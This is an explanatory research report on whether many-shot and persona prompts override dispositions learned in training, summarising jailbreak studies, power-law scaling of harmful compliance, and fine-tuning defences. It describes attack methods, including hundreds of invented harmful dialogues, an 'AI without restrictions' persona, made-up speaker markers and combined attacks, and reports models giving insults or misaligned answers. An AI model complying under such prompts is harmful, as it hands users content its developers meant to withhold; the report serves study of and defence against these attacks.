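# Can prompts override dispositions set in pretraining? Many-shot and persona prompts against aligned language models

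## What does it mean for a prompt to override a disposition?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to respond like a helpful, well-behaved assistant. Training leaves a model with dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across many prompts. For instance, an assistant usually answers politely and refuses to help with a crime.

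The prompt is the text a model receives before it replies, and it can work against those tendencies. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to be polite. A user then gives it two hundred sample exchanges in which an assistant answers ordinary questions rudely, followed by one new question. If it answers that question rudely too, the prompt has overridden the disposition. Nobody has retrained the model, so it will be polite again in a fresh conversation.

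Safety researchers study the effect because prompts can also override refusals. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described prompts containing up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. These prompts led models from Anthropic and other companies to comply too. Models can acquire dispositions early or late in training, and it matters to developers whether the early ones are harder to override this way.

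### Where dispositions come from

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts each token of an enormous text corpus, mostly from the web, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely next time. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer requests. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models: a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced only another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

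Predicting text well requires some model of the people who write it and appear in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "persona" for any character a language model has learned to simulate for this purpose, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI system. It argues that the assistant is one such character and inherits traits from the pretraining corpus. In one of its examples, researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. This goal is common in stories about AI takeover, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's later training would have rewarded that answer.

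*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt conditions it to act as a particular persona. "Aligned" roughly means in keeping with what developers and society want from the system. On this view, a base model told to speak as an AI assistant has tendencies towards aligned or misaligned behaviour before anyone has trained it to be an assistant. Alignment pretraining is the attempt to shape those tendencies by choosing or adding pretraining data.

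The last part of pretraining is often called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. It usually means a shorter phase with a falling learning rate (smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights) and more selected data, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Tice and colleagues put it at about the last tenth of base-model training. A model can already pick up assistant-like habits during midtraining. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of models with fully public training data, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix to prepare the models for later training. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic has used midtraining to add stories of AI systems behaving admirably.

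Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Researchers also call it fine-tuning, though that term can mean any further training on a smaller dataset. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three steps. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to instructions, including refusals of illegal requests. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, which also teaches it what not to write. The last step is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The polite assistant could have learned to be polite in any of these steps, or from a pretraining corpus in which assistants are courteous, and nobody could tell which from its everyday replies.

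### What a prompt changes

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. According to Anthropic, this was around 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, about the length of a long essay. By the spring of 2024, some models could process a million or more. The older windows could fit a few sample exchanges, but including hundreds in a prompt became practical only with the newer ones.

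Models pick up patterns from the text in their context window. If the prompt shows three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will probably supply the French. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it changes the context and the activity the context produces inside the network. Whatever the model picked up is gone when the conversation ends.

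*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyses a transformer block, the repeating unit of current language models, which combines a layer that relates tokens to one another with a layer that processes the result. The paper shows that running the block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context after a small, simply structured change to the second layer's weights. Two hundred rude exchanges in a prompt would then act somewhat like a temporary edit to the trained weights. The paper offers this as a possible explanation of in-context learning, and much about the mechanism remains unknown.

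Prompts override a disposition with demonstrations, a persona, or both. A demonstration, or "shot", is an example of a request and a response, which leaves the model to continue the pattern. A many-shot prompt contains dozens to hundreds of demonstrations of the same kind of behaviour. A persona prompt describes who is speaking. It might tell the model that it is a bad-tempered innkeeper without including any sample of the innkeeper's talk. Developers commonly use persona prompts to give the model a role and a tone in the system prompt, the text they place before anything the user types.

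Many-shot and persona prompts can create a disposition as well as override one. According to Marks and colleagues, before post-training became routine, researchers turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by showing it fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The two kinds of prompt also seem to work partly through the same mechanisms. In the same essay, Marks and colleagues cite work that located patterns of internal activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy, and found that training data, system prompts and in-context examples could all strengthen or weaken them. However, a persona prompt relies on a character the model already knows, while demonstrations can in principle establish a pattern that fits no familiar character.

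### Measuring how likely a reply is

Most of the research on many-shot prompts measures the probability of a rude reply, which is a matter of degree, rather than whether a given reply is rude. A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Suppose the rude reply is "Go away", with one token per word. With no demonstrations, the polite assistant gives "Go" a probability of 0.02 as the first token and "away" a probability of 0.5 after "Go". The reply then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

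Researchers take logarithms because sums are easier to handle than products of many small numbers. The reply's log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of its probability, 0.01, which is about −4.6. Dropping the minus sign gives the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, of 4.6. A lower NLL means a more likely reply, and an NLL of zero would mean certainty. If fifty rude demonstrations raise the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.8, the reply has probability 0.4 and its NLL falls to about 0.9. Pretraining uses the same quantity as its error signal. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) define the loss at each step as the negative log probability of the true next word.

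NLL shows changes that a count of rude replies would miss. If a reply's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, it will probably not appear in a hundred samples before or after the change, but its NLL falls from 11.5 to 6.9. However, NLL only measures particular replies chosen in advance, and a model may be rude in words nobody thought to test. Longer replies also tend to have higher NLLs because their probability is a product of more factors, so comparisons only make sense on the same replies.

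### What "as easily" can mean

Suppose two assistants are equally polite when given ordinary prompts, but one learned politeness in pretraining and the other in post-training. Does the same prompt override both dispositions equally easily? The assistants must start out equally polite because a more polite one may be harder to make rude, regardless of when it learned politeness.

For demonstrations, "as easily" can mean three things, and a model can be robust in one sense but weak in another. The invented figures below show the NLL of a rude reply as the number of rude demonstrations increases.

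| Assistant | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Less likely to be rude at the start | 16.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Slower to respond to demonstrations | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Levels off | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Overriding a disposition can mean that a prompt needs only as many demonstrations as it would with the baseline. The assistant in the second row needs ten times as many to reach any given NLL. That protects it when the context window is short, but much less when the window is long, because every tenfold increase in demonstrations still halves the NLL.

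Overriding a disposition can mean that *the effect grows at the same rate* as in the baseline. The assistant in the third row starts level with the baseline, but its NLL falls by only a quarter with each tenfold increase in demonstrations. To reach an NLL of 1.0, it would need about 17 million demonstrations, more than current context windows can hold.

"Override" can also mean that prompts drive both assistants to *the same end state*. In the fourth row, the NLL levels off at 4, so the probability of the rude reply levels off just under 2 per cent, however long the prompt becomes. Only this assistant has a guarantee that does not depend on the length of the context window.

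Researchers can separate the three in practice because, as Anthropic reported, the effect of demonstrations follows a power law with the number of examples. Persona prompts have no comparable count, so the natural comparison is how likely the unwanted behaviour is once the persona description is in place.

### Why the stage of training might matter, and why it might not

The simplest argument for pretraining is that it uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) lists token counts for two open models. Olmo 3 7B saw 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining proper, 150 billion in midtraining and an extension to longer contexts, and 45 billion in post-training. For SmolLM3, the figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. The stages before post-training therefore used about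 135 times as much data as post-training for Olmo 3 and about 300 times as much for SmolLM3. The gap in working time is narrower. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 on post-training, which included repeated runs to find good settings.

Volume might matter because of an effect that *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) calls elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a compressor of its training data. When further training disturbs the model, compression worsens more for the smaller dataset, so the model tends to keep the distribution it learned in pretraining and lose the one it learned in alignment training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws two predictions from this: pretrained models resist alignment at first, and more deeply aligned models revert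 faster when disturbed. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, training an aligned model back towards its unaligned state gave consistently lower loss than training in the forward direction, and the rebound was stronger in larger models.

The timing of training data may matter as well as its volume. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that what a model learns from data is more resistant to later fine-tuning if it sees that data early, and that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models.

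Elasticity and resistance to fine-tuning are hard to apply to prompts because both concern further training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a disposition might survive that because it is spread widely through them. A prompt leaves the weights as they are, so it would affect two assistants with the same weights identically, even if they had been trained differently. The stage of training that produced a disposition can therefore matter only if it leaves a difference in the weights that shows up under pressure, even though ordinary behaviour looks the same.

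Comparing token counts also overstates the influence of pretraining, because most of those trillions of tokens have nothing to do with how an assistant should treat a user, while much of post-training does. Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary says that the scale of post-training increased substantially during 2025 and that the company expects the trend to continue.

Even a small amount of training data can make a large difference to what prompts can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information must be added to a model, as data, weights or a prompt, for it to reach a given score in mathematics, translation and instruction following. A pretrained model could reach strong scores, but its best scores sometimes required gigabytes of added information. After post-training, the requirement fell by several orders of magnitude. Post-training evidently changes which behaviours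 a short addition, such as a prompt, can produce. Their tasks did not test whether it can also put behaviours out of a prompt's reach.

Older evidence comes from a harmless case in which demonstrations contradict something learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class from classification tasks with the labels swapped, so that a positive film review was labelled "negative". A model that followed these examples would score well below 50 per cent against the true labels. Small models' scores hardly changed. Among the large models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all of them swapped. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models still do not follow swapped labels. It tested open models of 1 to 12 billion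 parameters with a few swapped demonstrations, and none of their thousands of predictions was correct under the swapped labels.

Larger models presumably understand "negative" better, yet they followed the swapped labels more readily. Pretraining therefore seems to strengthen both the disposition and the ability to override it. Instruction tuning, which comes later, made the disposition harder to override, at least in this case. Google's PaLM models, with pretraining only, fell to as low as 31 per cent accuracy when all the labels were swapped, while the instruction-tuned versions of the same models never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning either makes models rely more on what they learned in pretraining or gives them more of the same kind of knowledge.

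That result may not carry over to manners or refusals. Nearly everyone who writes English agrees on what "negative" means, so the pretraining corpus uses the word consistently. But the corpus contains a lot of both polite and rude writing, so a base model given rude demonstrations only has to continue in a style it has already learned.

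## How does the effect of harmful demonstrations grow with their number?

Most of what researchers know about this question comes from Anthropic's 2024 experiments with many-shot prompts on 2023 models. The harmful replies in the demonstrations mostly came from a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

### The original experiments

The tests covered three kinds of behaviour. For malicious use, the researchers collected requests that a developer would want an assistant to refuse, in the categories of violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. For personality, they used yes/no questions to test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. For insults, they paired 568 harmless questions, on subjects like guitars and Cantonese opera, with abusive answers. The insult test is similar to the rude assistant case in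 the previous section, since the user asks for nothing improper and only the manner of the reply matters.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 2.0, but also ran the personality test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. To measure the effect, they sampled replies and had a classifier judge whether each was a refusal or potentially harmful. The classifier was right on 98 per cent of 2,000 replies that people had labelled. The researchers also computed the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of particular harmful replies, averaged over many questions.

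The judged rates for malicious requests to Claude 2.0, in per cent, were:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anthropic says that the method fails completely on Claude 2.0 with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. "Consistently" is a little strong for malicious requests, since with 205 demonstrations Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful reply to most of the violent or hateful ones. But the rates of harmful replies were still rising in the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

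The other two behaviours took fewer demonstrations to elicit. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough for every model tested to give the harmful answers close to 100 per cent of the time. Perhaps post-training had focused most on refusals. A one-word answer is also easier to change than a page of instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence of which disposition was stronger.

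A separate group within Anthropic repeated the malicious-use test with its own code and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31 per cent of the requests. The HarmBench paper had tested other attacks on the same model, and the most successful reached 2 per cent.

### The power law

The judged rates in the table barely move over the first eight demonstrations. The NLL is already falling by then, and on every task it falls along roughly the same kind of curve:

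NLL = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and C, α and K are constants that the researchers fit to the data. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

The line's intercept is log C. When K is zero, C is the NLL after one demonstration, so a higher C means that the harmful reply starts out less likely. The exponent α sets the line's slope, and so how quickly further demonstrations lower the NLL. Halving the NLL takes four times as many demonstrations if α = 0.5 and sixteen times as many if α = 0.25. K is the floor, the NLL that would remain after an unlimited number of demonstrations.

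The constants affect security differently, as an invented example shows. If K is zero, an attacker needs C^(1/α) demonstrations to bring the harmful reply to an NLL of 1, a probability of about 37 per cent. The last column gives the number needed for an NLL of 0.5, a probability of about 61 per cent.

| C | α | Demonstrations for NLL 1 | Demonstrations for NLL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 64 |
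| 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 256 | 4,096 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, whatever the target NLL. Halving α squares the number needed to reach an NLL of 1 and increases the number needed for each further reduction. With both changes (C = 8 and α = 0.25), reaching an NLL of 1 would take 4,096 demonstrations, because doubling C at the lower α multiplies the number needed by sixteen.

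Anthropic wanted defences that reduce the slope or raise the floor, but its own fine-tuning experiments mainly raised the intercept.

The simple power law gives no finite value for a prompt without demonstrations. In an appendix, Anthropic proposes a "bounded" version, NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is an extra constant. This curve starts at C + K, stays nearly flat while n is much smaller than n_c, and then approaches the simple power law. It fitted the psychopathy results of an older family of models well even at small n, though Anthropic concedes that the extra constant may be the only reason.

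The choice of formula matters when researchers compare slopes. If the bounded law holds with a floor of zero, the slope on the chart is only half of α at n = n_c, and it steepens from there. A model tested with a few dozen demonstrations could therefore seem to have a flat curve when the test had not reached the steep part.

### What moves the intercept and what moves the slope

Anthropic changed how the prompts in the insult test marked the two speakers. These changes shifted the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. If anything, they made insults more likely. Anthropic suggests that the new layouts differed from those the model had seen in alignment fine-tuning. If so, part of the politeness that post-training added depended on the format of the training dialogues, while the model's response to demonstrations did not.

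Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful reply. Anthropic's explanation is that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning in general. The result resembles the swapped-label experiments in the previous section, where only the larger models followed demonstrations that contradicted what they had learned.

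Whether a larger model learns faster from demonstrations or just ends up at a lower NLL may depend on the task and on which curve the researchers fit. For two harmless benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Anthropic found that a different formula fitted the results of older models of up to 52 billion parameters. In that formula, the exponent is the same for every model size, and size changes only the floor. The formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

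Anthropic also tested whether demonstrations on one topic carry over to another, this time using judged rates. When the final requests concerned deception, demonstrations from the discrimination category alone had no effect, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. For most of the other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the effect, though it still grew with the number of demonstrations. A varied set seems to establish a general pattern of compliance, whereas a narrow set is also consistent with an assistant that is willing to discuss only one subject.

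### Why harmless tasks follow a similar curve

Anthropic ran the same kind of measurement on the base model for Claude 2.0, using six datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. The NLL of the correct answers also fell according to power laws as the number of worked examples in the prompt grew.

This suggests that harmful demonstrations work through ordinary in-context learning, which the model acquires in pretraining. Consistent with this, the slopes were similar across the four malicious-use categories despite their very different content, and larger models often learned faster on both harmful and harmless tasks. If so, there is no special weakness to repair, and a defence that stopped a model from picking up harmful patterns might also make it worse at picking up useful ones, such as a customer's preferred format for reports.

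A shared shape is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because many unrelated processes produce power laws. Anthropic therefore analyzed a simplified model of a transformer to see whether a plausible mechanism would produce one. In this model, each demonstration yields a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the task. One component of the network averages these vectors, and the remaining layers use the average to answer the final question. The random error in an average of n vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To a first approximation, errors in opposite directions cancel, which leaves an effect proportional to the square of the error, or 1/n. The probability of a harmful reply therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1.

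The derivation shows that simple averaging can produce power laws. But it predicts the same exponent for models of every size, whereas the measured slopes differed, so it is at most part of the explanation. Other researchers derive similar curves by treating the model as a Bayesian reasoner that updates on each demonstration.

### What an average can hide

Anthropic's curves are averages over many questions, and an average can follow a power law even when the curve for each question does not. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a different quantity, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt at a single problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But earlier studies had found that the negative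 logarithm of the average success rate across problems fell much more slowly, as a power law.

The average follows a power law because of the hardest problems. A benchmark usually includes some on which p is tiny, and these remain unsolved long after the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law holds when the number of such problems grows in a particular way as p approaches zero. They confirmed the pattern on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Repeated attempts eventually succeeded on every request, so it lacked the very hard cases, and its average did not follow a power law, which supports the explanation.

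This result concerns repeated attempts rather than demonstrations, so it does not carry over directly, but the same arithmetic could apply. Suppose the NLL of every question starts at 8 and shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, at a rate that varies across questions. If those rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per demonstration, the average NLL after 90 demonstrations is 0.8, while a question with exactly the mean rate has an NLL of about 0.001. The questions that improve slowly keep the average high, and as demonstrations accumulate it approaches a power law with a slope of 1. If the rates instead follow a gamma distribution, a more flexible family of curves, the average is exactly Anthropic's bounded law with a floor of zero, and α depends only on how unequal the rates are.

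In that case, a flatter curve would mean that the questions had become more unequal, not necessarily that the model learned more slowly from demonstrations. A floor could also be misleading. If the NLL fell to zero on nine questions in ten and stayed at 10 on the rest, the average would level off at 1, and a reader might conclude that the model was partly protected on every question. Anyone who claims that a training method has changed the slope or the floor should therefore also show curves for individual questions.

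### Content, length or both?

The power law relates the effect of demonstrations to their number. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption that this effect comes from their harmful content. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured the attack success rate on 50 requests, after removing any that models answered without demonstrations.

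Attack success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, whether that length was filled with 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations. The topic of the demonstrations made little difference. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers led to at least as much compliance as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text did comparably well. Success rates typically peaked in prompts of 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

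In almost all of these tests, however, the prompt also instructed the model to act as an AI without restrictions, which this report counts as a persona prompt. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction to be helpful, the models mostly refused, though compliance rose near the maximum length. The persona instruction already specified what to do, so the harmless filler did not have to, and its length may instead have weakened the model's disposition to refuse.

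In the same paper, harmful demonstrations made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B more compliant and harmless ones did not, as the original account would predict. After instruction tuning, harmful demonstrations became less effective and harmless ones became more effective. One possible reason is that instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions as well as to refuse some of them, and a long run of answered questions strengthens the habit of answering.

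Content mattered more in later experiments. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and found that the attacks' success rate rose steadily with the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of the prompt and how harmful they were. Harmless demonstrations counteracted the harmful ones. Anthropic's failure to elicit deception with demonstrations of discrimination also shows that content can matter. Length and content probably both contribute, and their relative effects probably depend on the model and the rest of the prompt.

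Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the internal activity of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, at the end of a fixed harmful request. They plotted this activity on axes that separate harmful from harmless requests. After one demonstration, the activity lay among the harmful requests. It moved steadily away at 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and at 16 it lay among the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, building on the equivalence between context and weight changes that Dherin and colleagues described. Their derivation is an approximation that holds only for small changes, but the gradual movement fits an effect that builds up with each demonstration.

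They also found that a demonstration's effect depends on its position. Adding one example of a refusal to the start of a many-shot prompt reduced Llama's compliance from 63.5 to 58 per cent. Adding it in the middle reduced compliance to 42.5 per cent, and adding it at the very end, after the harmful request, reduced compliance to 4.2 per cent. A formula that depends only on n cannot represent this effect of position.

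Kim and colleagues also object to using NLL. On Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the NLL of harmful replies fell consistently as demonstrations accumulated, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. One would expect this if the replies started out extremely unlikely. Their other objection is harder to answer. NLL tends to fall in longer contexts whatever they contain, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with a change in the model's disposition to comply. Comparing harmful with harmless demonstrations of the same length would help separate the effect of length from the effect of harmful content.

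NLL is easiest to translate into how often a model gives an answer when the reply is short. For a yes/no question, an NLL of 0.1 means the model gives the harmful answer about 90 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, by contrast, Anthropic compared older models at NLLs between 70 and 170, from which readers can infer very little about how often a model would solve a problem.

### Results on newer models

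According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported that fine-tuning had improved Llama 3.1's defences against many-shot prompts. Published tests on models from 2024 and 2025 show lower rates in the larger commercial systems, though the effect has not disappeared. None of the tests described here includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Chen and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 32 to 256. Qwen2.5 7B's success rate rose from 22 to 39.5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's peaked at 63.5 per cent with 64 demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were much more resistant, but their rates also rose, to 10.7 and 12.1 per cent with 256 demonstrations. In the main comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates of about 10 per cent. The paper labels those figures as 32-demonstration results, but its rates for the two small models in that comparison match those it reports elsewhere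 for longer prompts.

The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates that Kim and colleagues found on the same model. The two teams used different requests, demonstrations and judges, and any of these can greatly affect the measured rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared ways of scoring eight attacks on three open models. One family of attacks had an average success rate of 96 per cent when the researchers searched replies for keywords, but 2.7 per cent when a language model judged them under stricter instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. A rise within one study is therefore much more informative than a difference in rates between two studies.

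In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the effect of demonstrations also depends on the amount of reasoning, a factor the original law does not include. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which contained demonstrations of a wrong answer. More demonstrations made the wrong answer more likely, but for any given number of them, its probability tended towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. In some cases, a little reasoning initially made the wrong answer more likely, apparently because the model needed it to work out the pattern in the demonstrations.

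On harmful requests, many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and up to 25 per cent when the researchers reworded the requests. Extra reasoning did not clearly help with the reworded requests. Zaremba and colleagues say this is because it was often unclear whether a reply broke the rules. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning gave the most protection to models that were already robust. Reasoning may therefore strengthen the robustness a model gained in training but be unable to replace it.

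Afonin et al. (2026) report less reassuring results in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. They gave Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models demonstrations of bad behaviour in one narrow area, then asked harmless questions about something else. The models sometimes gave misaligned answers. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered three frontier models, the rates of misaligned answers were between 2 and 17 per cent with 64 demonstrations and up to 58 per cent with 256. Larger models were typically more susceptible, as Anthropic also found, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

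The choice of final requests may explain why this differs from Anthropic's result that narrow demonstrations do not carry over to a new topic. Anthropic used requests that Claude 2.0 had learned to refuse, while Afonin and colleagues used harmless ones. A narrow set of demonstrations may be enough to change the character of an ordinary answer but not to override a refusal. Afonin and colleagues explain their results as a conflict between safety and the tendency to follow the context. Misaligned answers became rarer when they instructed the models to put safety first, and more common when they told them to put the context first.

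## Does fine-tuning change the slope or only the intercept?

Two teams have trained models to resist many-shot prompts and compared the curves before and after training. Anthropic found that training raised the intercept and left the slope about the same. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that training flattened the slope, often completely. The two papers share an author, Nina Panickssery, and the 2025 study reused Anthropic's insult data.

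### Anthropic's training experiments

Anthropic first tested whether more of the usual post-training would solve the problem. The researchers fitted the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using the insult test for both and requests about deception for reinforcement learning only. Harmful replies became less likely when the prompt contained few examples, so the intercept rose. The slope did not fall, and the floor did not shift significantly.

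Part of that rise might have had little to do with politeness. Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability on its most likely replies, which raises the NLL of every other reply, rude or not. Raising the temperature reverses some of this by evening out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Anthropic tried six temperatures on Claude 2.0, and the best one lowered the intercept slightly, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

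The researchers then trained a model on many-shot prompts, each with 1 to 10 demonstrations and a final question. The demonstration questions, their answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, but the target reply was always harmless. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept again rose and the slope hardly changed.

The same training did flatten the curve for demonstrations with harmless answers, so adding more of them no longer made a harmless reply more likely. The model had presumably already learned to reply that way, so the examples added nothing. Harmful demonstrations still moved it towards behaviour it had not been trained to produce.

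Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts also raised the intercept without changing the slope. Anthropic took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. A preference model, which scores replies according to human preferences, penalised harmful ones. The result was the same when the researchers varied how much of the training data consisted of many-shot prompts.

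In that experiment, the harmless replies in the test set also became less likely. Anthropic suggests that the model's style had moved away from that of the replies. If so, the same change in style could explain some of the rise in the intercept for harmful replies, because a model can become less likely to write one particular insult without becoming less insulting.

### What a higher intercept is worth

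If the floor is zero, raising log C by 1 multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs by e^(1/α), which is about 7 when α is 0.5 and about 55 when α is 0.25. Anthropic accepts that this might be enough to protect a model with a limited context window.

In the earlier example with C = 8 and α = 0.5, reaching an NLL of 0.5 took 256 demonstrations. These would fill about 87,000 tokens if they were as long as the ones in Anthropic's malicious-use tests. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 1,024 demonstrations, or about 350,000 tokens, which is too long for a 200,000-token window but fits easily in a million-token one.

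An attacker can also lower the intercept again. Anthropic found that combining many-shot prompts with another published attack made harmful replies more likely at every length tested. If the second attack halved C in the example, 256 demonstrations would be enough again. Anthropic therefore doubts that a defence can last if it leaves the slope unchanged. Shortening the context window would help but would make the model less useful.

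### A model whose curve became flatter

Chat models receive each turn of a conversation with special markers that identify the speaker. A company that hosts a model can remove these markers from anything a user types, a defence called input sanitisation. An invented dialogue then has to use made-up markers, which the model may not recognise.

Ackerman and Panickssery combined this defence with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on about 4,000 examples. Each many-shot example contained either 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults or 8 to 49 of compliance with harmful requests. Half used the ordinary markers and half used made-up ones. All ended with a refusal or a polite answer, and the model learned only from that last reply. The rest of the data was ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, included to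 preserve the model's other abilities.

The tests used prompts with up to 48 demonstrations on insults and three collections of harmful requests, two of which came from sources not used in training. Before fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies fell as demonstrations accumulated, though less steeply with made-up markers. Fine-tuning flattened the slope further and often eliminated it. With made-up markers, the fine-tuned model also gave harmful replies higher NLLs.

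Two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged replies to the longest prompts, which had 28 demonstrations for the third collection of harmful requests and 48 for the other tests. The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude judged appropriate.

| Test | Ordinary markers, before | Ordinary markers, after | Made-up markers, before | Made-up markers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
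| Harmful requests, training source | 56 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 100 | 27 | 99 |

GPT-4 Turbo's figures were within three points of these, except that it accepted 46 per cent of the original model's replies in the insult test with made-up markers.

Without demonstrations, the two models behaved almost identically. The judges accepted 92 to 99 per cent of the original model's replies and 96 to 100 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. But after 48 demonstrations of insults, one model was almost always rude and the other almost never was. Ordinary use would not have revealed this difference.

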